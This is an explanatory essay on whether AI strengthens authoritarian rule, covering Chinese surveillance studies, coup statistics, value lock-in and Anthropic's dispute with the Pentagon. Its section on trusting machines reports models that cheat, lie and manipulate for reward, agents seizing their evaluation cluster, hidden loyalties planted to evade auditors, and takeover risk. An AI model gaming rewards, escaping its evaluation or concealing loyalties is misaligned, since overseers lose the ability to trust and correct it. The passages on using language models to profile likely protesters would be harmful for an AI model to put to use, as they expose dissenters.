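Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that China built in stages. The first phase connected population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted their local police, who could stop them. The second phase added street cameras.

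Some places finished each phase earlier than others. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests in those places with changes over the same years in places without a finished system. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between places and any national trend, but it works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

After the first phase, security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6% more in counties with a finished system than in the others. In one set of estimates, the average county with a finished system spent about 29 million yuan more on security, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture than it would have without one. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. In the counties that tried out the cameras, political arrests rose by about 0.1 a year, while the average across all counties was 0.13 arrests a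 year.

Xu measured what governments did, but not whether protests fell as a result. The data also come mostly from before police had good face recognition, since the spending figures end in 2007 and the arrest figures in 2017. By 2017, arrests in the pilot counties had fallen back to about the same level as elsewhere. This may be because police had already caught most of the activists or because activists had learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which.

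### How people react to being watched

People seem to get used to surveillance. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people more obedient at first, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance did not bring it back. Chen and Zhan think people gradually learned how risky it really was to break the rules.

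It is less clear that surveillance makes people resent the government, as Carrozza and colleagues at PRIO suggest it may. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with more cameras. An earlier version (Feng, Ma and colleagues) also linked cameras to a greater sense of security and more satisfaction with the government. Some of that satisfaction may be genuine, since most people dislike crime. But people who know the state is watching them also have a good reason to give safe answers in surveys.

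### From fewer protests to longer rule

None of these studies shows that AI keeps the CCP in power, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't interpret their results that way. They compared cities within one country, whose regime did not fall. Such a comparison would miss the effect of face recognition if it deterred people equally all over China, and would exaggerate the benefit if it only moved protests from one city to another. Some local protests may even help the party by revealing which officials are causing trouble.

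*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16%. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9% and protests 23%. Preventing protest has therefore become more important to dictators' survival, though many still lose power in other ways.

When a dictatorship did more to monitor, filter or shut down the internet and social media, as rated by experts, it had a lower risk of protest the following year. In Cambodia, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and set up a "Cyber War Team" after a fraudulent election in 2013. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, although the government had also used a lot of physical violence. Across all the countries studied, digital repression went together with more torture and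 imprisonment, so it did not replace them.

The regimes that used more digital repression lasted slightly longer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence either way. Few regimes fall in any given year, so 17 years of data could easily miss a real effect, and many of the methods counted as digital repression, such as shutting down the internet, don't need AI.

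Results from China may not apply to countries that buy Chinese equipment. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries and finds that digital repression increased in the autocracies that received the technology but not in the democracies. In Uganda, Huawei engineers helped security officials intercept the messages of the opposition leader Bobi Wine. But The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that hardware alone won't give other regimes China's capacity for surveillance, which also depends on the Communist Party's organisation. A government without grid workers may be able to identify organisers but lack the people to act against them.

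### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that some of these limits will remain however good AI becomes. A system that looks for future opponents has to estimate how dangerous each person is, and somebody has to decide what level of risk justifies action. If the threshold is low, police will harass many harmless people, who may then turn against the government, but if it is high, more real opponents will escape. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and expect regimes to swing between the two mistakes.

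The dilemma is worst when real opponents are rare, as in the earlier calculation for Xinjiang. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine ten real threats among a million people. A system that classified both threats and harmless people with 99% accuracy would catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. They conclude that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic.

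More processing power doesn't change the arithmetic by itself, but greater accuracy makes a big difference to the result.

| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | about 1 in 11 |

In a country of 1.4 billion people, a system with 99% accuracy would flag about 14 million people. At 99.99%, it would flag about 154,000, which is still a lot, but the authorities in Xinjiang alone sent 200,000 officials on home visits. So Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that there will always be a trade-off, but better AI could make it much easier for a regime to manage.

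Nobody knows whether such accuracy is possible. Developers would need many examples of real opponents to train and test the system, and there are few. Some people also decide to protest only on the day itself, for example because of something that happened that morning, so there would be no plan for the system to find the night before.

### Could AI check its own suspicions?

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to cause delays because alerts will arrive faster than analysts can read them. Language models could remove much of that delay. If a second AI system reviewed all 10,000 false flags with a 1% error rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, only 100 harmless people would remain on the list, the same number as with a single system that was 99.99% accurate. An analyst spending half an hour on each file would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years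 of full-time work, while many copies of a model could review the same files in an afternoon.

In practice, the two systems would probably make some of the same mistakes, because they would use much of the same data. If a phone company had registered a number to the wrong person, both systems would flag that person. If half of the 10,000 false flags came from errors like this, which the second system could never detect, it would clear nearly all of the other 5,000 but leave about 5,050 harmless people on the list. To do much better, the police would need new information, perhaps from tapping phones or questioning neighbours.

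People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. They invent new slang, leave their phones at home or talk in person, so a system trained on their earlier behaviour becomes less accurate. Language models can counter some of these changes. Avoiding phones also makes it harder for an organiser to recruit people, and in Xinjiang, a phone that disappeared from the network was itself a reason for suspicion.

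The calibration dilemma also assumes that punishing harmless people harms the regime. It may do the regime little harm when the victims are a small minority, as the Uyghurs are in China. A regime may even benefit from some mistakes, because they frighten everyone else. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that people often obey because they believe the system works better than it does. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They think the bluff fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes. That seems more likely when the system misjudges members of the majority, whose relatives include officials, police and soldiers.

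The numbers are also very different if the regime wants to find everyone who disagrees with it, as in the surveillance Amodei describes. Suppose 100,000 of the million people privately oppose the government. A 99% accurate system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 others, so 11 out of 12 flags would be right. The regime could hardly imprison 99,000 people out of every million, but it could deny them jobs or travel. Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela did something similar without AI in 2004, when it identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and gave their names to officials. Xu cites research that found these voters' earnings fell by 5%.

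### The dictator's information problem

Rulers who punish criticism find it hard to learn what people really think. Democratic leaders can learn it from elections, newspapers and open protest. In a dictatorship, many people pretend to be loyal, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". Officials also report whatever suits their careers. They may hide unrest when the leadership demands stability or exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance.

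AI can solve part of this problem. People's messages and movements may reveal opposition they would never admit to in a survey, and a grid worker can't easily claim to have been on patrol if location data show his phone was at home. Frantz and colleagues note that the CCP often leaves complaints about local corruption online to monitor local officials. A language model could summarise millions of such complaints for the leadership without the officials concerned handling them first.

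But fear also affects the data that AI learns from. Xu accepts that more arrests may teach people to hide their views better, which would worsen the information problem in the long run. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies selling surveillance systems have a reason to exaggerate how well the systems work. Leaders may also trust a risk score more than an official's report, even if the score is based on the same false figures.

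AI probably helps a ruler more with finding individual opponents than with predicting a revolt. For example, 10,000 people in a city might be willing to join a march, but only if at least 1,000 others were already marching. Nobody marches, so the surveillance system correctly reports that the city is quiet. But if a scandal brought 1,000 other people onto the streets, the 10,000 would follow. To predict this, the ruler would need to know both what people think and what they would do in a situation that has never occurred.

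### China's health codes and the 2022 protests

During the COVID pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones. A red code could confine someone to their home. Liu's *Digital Governance, Dataveillance, and Participatory Panopticon* describes how surveillance in this period came to rely more on data than on cameras, and to focus more on preventing events than on investigating them.

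Some people received red codes by mistake and had no good way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province also reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian use both as evidence of the weaknesses of automated control, but only the mistaken codes have much to do with the calibration dilemma. In Henan, the code did what the officials wanted, and the damage came when people found out about the misuse.

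In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to search for. Online censorship did not stop the protests from spreading. Carrozza and colleagues point out that a post can reach many people in the hours before censors remove it, and that people can infer from its removal that something important has happened.

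On December 7, the government lifted many of the restrictions. It also detained some protesters, and police could trace even people who had covered their faces. Surveillance had failed to prevent the protests but helped the police punish people afterwards. The party gave up an unpopular policy and stayed in power. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed to that decision, because the lockdowns were also damaging the economy and becoming difficult to enforce.

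These events are compatible with the evidence that face recognition reduces unrest. Identifying a few organisers may be enough to stop a local wage protest, but it does much less when people in many cities are angry about the same thing and need little organising. Carrozza and colleagues accept that there might have been more protests without surveillance, so the rise in recorded protests does not prove that surveillance is useless.

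### Iran in 2026

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI street cameras to detect women not wearing the compulsory hijab, but many women continued to defy the rule. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions joined protests across all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The government survived by killing protesters. Its forces used live ammunition and had help from foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

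This was only a partial test of AI surveillance, because the cameras enforced a dress code and Iran has nothing like China's network of databases and local officials. A better system might have found more organisers beforehand, but it might not have made much difference once millions of people were on the streets. By then, the government depended on men who were willing to shoot, so it would matter a great deal if machines could replace them.

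## Could AI make authoritarian rule permanent?

AI could plausibly help an authoritarian regime last much longer, mainly by reducing its need for people who might turn against it. Permanent rule would be much harder to achieve, because it would require AI that kept doing what the ruler wanted for generations after the ruler died, and nobody yet knows how to build that.

### How dictators fall

Most dictators who lose power against their will lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

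| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any removal by an insider as a coup, even if no soldiers took part, as when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Other researchers use narrower definitions. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, cites a dataset with only about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, but coups still account for more than half of them.

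A coup often replaces the leader but leaves the regime in place. The Soviet Communist Party, for example, ruled for another 27 years after Khrushchev fell. This helps explain why coups were less prominent in Frantz and colleagues' figures, which count regimes instead of leaders.

Rulers also need the support of insiders to survive a revolt. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the square. But protests spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial. Iran's government survived much larger protests in January 2026 because its security forces kept shooting protesters.

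*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonises them or does too much harm to the people they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Both restraints weaken as AI takes over the work of soldiers, police and spies.

### Replacing the enforcers and watching the rest

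Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, predicts, as Amodei does, that AI will replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders. These systems could be loyal to one person, who could later replace even the allies who helped in the takeover.

A ruler might not need to automate the whole army to be protected from it. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so a fairly small robot guard might be enough to hold off the rest of the army. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. At $1 an hour, 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $880 million a year, which many governments could afford. But no robot can yet do a soldier's or a police officer's whole job.

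Russia has already replaced some news anchors with AI. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its anchors don't exist, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she ran onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes these examples and accompanies a Foreign Affairs article that its author wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier.

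The essay also describes how AI could help a ruler control the people who remain. A general good enough to win a war is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators have often preferred loyal but mediocre people, even if the state was badly run as a result. AI could flag changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. A ruler who could watch capable people this closely might risk appointing more of them.

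Svolik's theory suggests that such monitoring could have a larger effect. A new dictator usually shares power with allies, whose only way to deter the dictator from taking more power is to threaten a coup. Because they can't be sure a coup would succeed, they may let a small power grab pass, and then another, until they are too weak to resist. Svolik calls a ruler who gets this far an "established autocrat". Examples include Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, and Stalin, who stayed in power until a stroke killed him. Svolik expects few dictators to reach this position, but more might if AI made plotting riskier.

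### Income that does not depend on workers

Citizens also have some power over a ruler because the state depends on what they produce. In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone cites the political scientist Michael Ross's finding that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers. A likely reason is that a government with oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens' work. The same would be true of a government whose economy ran mostly on AI and robots. Forethought adds that strikes might then fail because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

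Oil does not protect rulers completely, though. Strikes by oil workers helped to bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979. The workers were a small share of the population, but the state could not manage without them. Rulers of an automated economy would be vulnerable in the same way if a small group of people could still shut down the power stations or datacentres.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because it will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. If AI takes most people's jobs while the police are still human, the regime will have to rely on officers whose relatives are out of work. But the unemployed will have much less power over the government if machines have replaced the police by then.

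### Outliving the ruler

Even an established autocrat dies, and the successor may want something different. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan, in his preview on Econlib, thought technology might solve the problem that succession poses for authoritarian regimes.

AI might make authoritarian rule permanent through lock-in, in which a regime or its values persist for a very long time because there is no longer a way to change them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare this to religions and constitutions, which can last for centuries partly because people can copy the founding texts unchanged. A ruler could train a model to carry out a particular set of wishes, save a snapshot of it, and regularly replace the working copies with fresh copies of the snapshot. This would undo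 any drift from the ruler's values.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or more if backed by most of the world's economic and military power. Storing the values would be the easy part, because a computer can check copies of the AI model against each other for errors, which no human institution can do with its members' beliefs. If the computer keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, going with the majority reduces the chance of an error in that bit to about three in a million. More copies would reduce it further.

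People can disagree about what a text means even when it is copied perfectly, as believers have often done over scripture. A snapshot of an AI system has an advantage over a text alone, because it also preserves a way of interpreting the text. But the AI would still face questions that the ruler never imagined, and nobody could ask a dead ruler whether its answers were right.

The snapshot would also go out of date. Caplan describes a similar dilemma for totalitarian states with human leaders. Such states need to shield future leaders from foreign ideas so that they won't change the system, but a state that shuts out foreign ideas falls behind its rivals. A regime run by AI would have to choose between keeping an old model while its rivals improved theirs and switching to a new model that might not share the old one's values. The old model could at least test the new one far more thoroughly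 than a dictator can test an heir, and a regime with no rivals might not need to upgrade at all.

Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's argument about AI, and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. The argument is now much more detailed but still theoretical.

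### The difference between long and permanent

A regime with a 4% chance of collapsing each year will last 25 years on average (1 / 0.04). If AI cut that risk by three quarters, to 1%, the average would rise to 100 years. This would be a disaster for the extra generations who had to live under the regime, but almost no such regime would last a thousand years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
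|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 2% | practically zero |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Svolik's figures give a rough idea of what AI would have to prevent. They describe leaders, not regimes, so this estimate assumes that the 4% annual risk of a regime ending divides among causes in the same proportions. If AI prevented only removals by insiders, the risk would fall to about 1.3% a year and the average regime would last 77 years. If it also prevented every uprising and all public pressure to democratise, only assassins and foreign armies would remain. The risk would then be just under 0.5% a year and the average regime would last about 210 years, but a regime would still be very unlikely to survive for a thousand.

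These risks affect each other. Uprisings often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot, so replacing soldiers with obedient machines would reduce the risk of a successful uprising as well as the risk of a coup. But a ruler whom nobody can remove may make worse mistakes, such as starting a war with a stronger country.

A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of collapse keeps falling towards zero fast enough. If the risk started at 1% and halved every 50 years, the regime would have slightly under a 50% chance of never collapsing. But if the risk after t years were 1 / (100 + t), which also starts at 1% and approaches zero, the regime would have a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years and would be certain to collapse eventually. A regime might manage the faster decline if it kept learning how to protect itself and no new threats appeared. New threats seem very likely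 over centuries, unless the regime also controlled what anyone else could invent.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. If such a government were certain to arise and faced the same risk of collapse every year, a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years would imply a yearly risk of about 0.3% and an average life of more than 300 years, compared with about 70 years for the Soviet Union. A more natural way to get 5% is to assume that such a government would probably never arise or would soon fall, but that there is a small chance of one that is almost indestructible. The disagreement about permanence is mostly about whether an almost indestructible government is possible.

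### Can the ruler trust the machines?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* does not consider permanent totalitarian rule particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world, as well as serious technical challenges such as controlling its own AI.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that machines can only simulate loyalty to a party or a nation. This may not matter much to a ruler, since many officials already feign loyalty. Whether the machines would still obey in a real crisis matters more, and no test can fully reproduce those conditions.

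Current training methods don't reliably produce the behaviour that developers want. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that these methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and Christiano thinks no proposed remedy is dependable yet. AI agents that OpenAI was testing once took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

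Dictators already face a similar problem with officials who report whatever suits their careers. A security AI might report that a province was calm because such reports scored well in training. The ruler would then get reports faster, but they would still be unreliable.

Somebody could also make the AI disloyal on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that developers can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that auditors miss if they can examine only the models' answers. Forethought worries that once AI does most of the work of AI development, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached the army's AI systems. It thinks that anyone who tried to plant one in a prominent model today would find it very hard to hide the attempt from colleagues.

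But human loyalty is hard to verify too, and an AI model, unlike a general, can be tested in a million simulated coups before a ruler trusts it with military power. Copies of a model also behave much more alike than soldiers do, so a ruler who has tested one copy knows a lot about the others.

But this similarity also means that one fault could affect the whole army. Suppose a ruler has 100 commanders, each with a 2% chance of turning traitor in a given year, independently of the others. On average two will, and the other 98 can stop them. If a single model with the same 2% chance controls the whole army, nobody is left to stop it if it turns. The ruler could buy models from several developers and set them to watch each other, much as dictators have often kept rival security forces. That would help less if the developers had used similar methods and data, because their models might then share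 faults.

The difficulty of trusting AI systems is a stronger objection to permanent rule than to long rule. Machines that were only more reliable than generals could still help a regime last decades longer. Permanent rule would require every new model to be almost perfectly loyal, with nobody left who could correct a mistake.

If the ruler's AI escaped control, the ruler's subjects might still not be free, because the AI could take over. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

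### Engineers, suppliers and hackers

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines will still need people to run the machines. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* points out that AI systems depend on a small staff of engineers and data scientists. These people could gain the kind of power over a ruler that generals have now, and the ruler might not understand their work well enough to know what they were doing.

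A small staff is easier to pay well and watch closely than an army, and AI might eventually do the engineers' jobs too. The essay describes a conversation with a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. If the researcher is right, the engineers' power would be temporary, though it would be greatest while they were building the systems meant to replace them.

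Most autocracies would also depend on foreign AI developers. China is the only autocracy with developers near the frontier, so another authoritarian government that automated its police would probably use a Chinese or American model, and might not be able to tell whether the model had been secretly trained to serve someone else. Its dictator could be safe from local generals but vulnerable to the model's supplier.

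Hackers would be another danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful cyberattack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks on an army only weaken it. A coup in a state with an automated army might need only a few people with the right access, whereas one that relies on human soldiers requires the cooperation of many officers, any of whom might report the plot.

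### Getting past the people who would lose their jobs

The ruler also has to survive the transition from people to machines. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because human enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey.

They can also resist the technology itself. A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The officials under scrutiny objected, and in 2019 local governments began to roll the system back. This happened even though Zero Trust threatened only dishonest officials and China has a very powerful central government. Generals who expected robots to replace them would have more reason to resist than these officials did, and they could use weapons to do it.

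This gives insiders a reason to act early. If Svolik is right that only the threat of a coup protects a dictator's allies, they would see from a plan to automate the army that they were about to lose that protection. A careful ruler would automate slowly and find an ordinary military reason for each step, perhaps sending drones to the front first, then to the borders and finally to the capital. A war would make this easier. Forethought expects competition between armies to push them to automate anyway, so the generals might have to choose between accepting automation and risking defeat by a country that had already automated.

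Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. Replacing office workers would reduce leaks and bribery but would do little to protect a ruler from a coup.

### Rivals abroad, or none

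Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data, and it is even less likely against a country with nuclear weapons. Rival states pressure a regime mainly by competing with it. They show its citizens that people can live differently, and they force it to keep up with new technology. Equally repressive rivals would exert less pressure because they would not offer that example, but they could still overtake a regime that stopped changing.

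A world government would have no rivals, which is why Caplan considers any movement towards one the greatest political danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways very rapid growth might produce such a government. One country or coalition could become more powerful than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to manage the new technology. A world government might then last for an extremely long time, because AI could preserve its constitution and it would have no competitors to outgrow it.

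The second route complicates the case for international controls on dangerous technology. Caplan warns that creating a world government to prevent other global catastrophes could lead to global totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours likewise notes that totalitarians could capture institutions created to monitor and enforce global rules. However, an agency that inspects datacentres would pose a threat comparable to a world government only if governments also gave it an army or control of most of the world's AI.

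## Is the danger confined to authoritarian states?

The danger is not confined to authoritarian states. Democratic governments use some of the same surveillance tools as autocracies, and the United States has the strongest AI. These tools are still less dangerous in a democracy, because courts, voters, journalists and officials can sometimes stop a government from misusing them. But that protection could weaken if AI lets a few people do work that used to take thousands.

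### What democratic checks can stop

Democracies sometimes give up surveillance they already have. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, Congress restricted the programme and then ended it, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make phone companies hand over a week of someone's location data, and in June 2026 it extended that protection to shorter periods. Russia, by contrast, ignored a European Court of Human Rights ruling against face recognition in the Moscow metro.

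These checks can't work until somebody finds out what the government is doing. A secret programme with a large staff always risks a leak, and AI could make the staff much smaller. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the same rate, it would take almost four million agents to keep files on today's roughly 260 million adults, and some of them would surely talk. A small team could have language models compile the files instead.

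People can also refuse orders, and Amodei thinks trained soldiers are more likely than a drone army to object to illegal ones. But a government can replace people who object. In February 2025, soon after becoming defense secretary, Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force without explanation, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands* (2026). That month he said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". Military lawyers advise commanders on what the law allows, so a promise to use AI only lawfully depends partly on their independence.

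A democracy may also become an autocracy. Venezuela was a democracy when it elected Hugo Chávez, whose government later kept lists of the voters who had tried to remove him. If a democracy had a 1% chance of becoming an autocracy each year, its chance of becoming one within 30 years would be about 26%. The new rulers would inherit whatever cameras and databases earlier governments had built.

### Similar systems under different governments

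Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang platform and the Moscow metro's cameras with four systems from countries that hold competitive elections: the American company Flock Safety's licence plate cameras, British police vans with live face recognition, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza as targets. They examined ten stages of each system's life, from the first idea to its current use, and looked for features that could help a government punish opponents, single out minorities or avoid scrutiny.

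Such features have been found under every type of government. Flock's license plate cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities, and many belong to businesses or homeowners' associations, which face weaker oversight than the police. Federal agencies can use informal data-sharing to get around state laws. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague to audit. Israel said its analysts verified the targets chosen by Lavender, its military AI system, but investigative reports found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, checking only that the person was male.

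Sania and colleagues left the features that restrain misuse for later research, so their study can't show how much democracy helps. Some of their evidence does suggest a difference. Amsterdam's program was the only one of the six that officials formally shut down, after audits found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. The authorities had let outsiders evaluate that program and the British vans, while little is known about how the other four were tested. The examples of police detaining people before any protest come from Moscow and Xinjiang.

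Democratic checks mostly protect a country's own citizens, so they are a better safeguard against repression at home than against domination abroad. Israel, for example, holds competitive elections, but the people in Gaza whom its military's AI system Lavender marked as targets could not vote in them.

### Buying data without a warrant

American agencies get around the Supreme Court's rulings on location data by buying it from commercial brokers. They say they need a warrant only to force a company to hand it over. Just Security cites a 2020 report that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon doesn't count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so it can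 call such surveillance illegal while continuing to buy the data.

Language models make the data more revealing. Older software linked records that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. A language model can also recognise people by what they write and how they write it, and researchers have used AI agents to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Models can often infer someone's politics from text that never mentions politics. An analyst could therefore ask for a list of everyone likely to attend a protest. Some names would be wrong, but an analyst who expects more blame for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm has good reason to act on the list anyway.

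The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced the previous administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum in which it promised to respect civil liberties but didn't explain how. The Just Security article is by a writer at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for civil liberties. It shows that the law leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has used language models to profile Americans.

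### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set limits of its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

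The chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that some of it, such as the purchase of personal data, is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them, and he had offered to help improve their reliability.

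The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. In a later memo he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two limits covered broad kinds of use and gave Anthropic no role in particular operations.

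The Pentagon's position has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This argument is persuasive as long as the law forbids the worst uses, but Amodei doubts that it does.

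At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

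Two courts have since reached different results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had it. She also noted that, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

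In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case, under a different law. The majority said the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on Claude's earlier refusal to answer researchers at a government agency. The third judge had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

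In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

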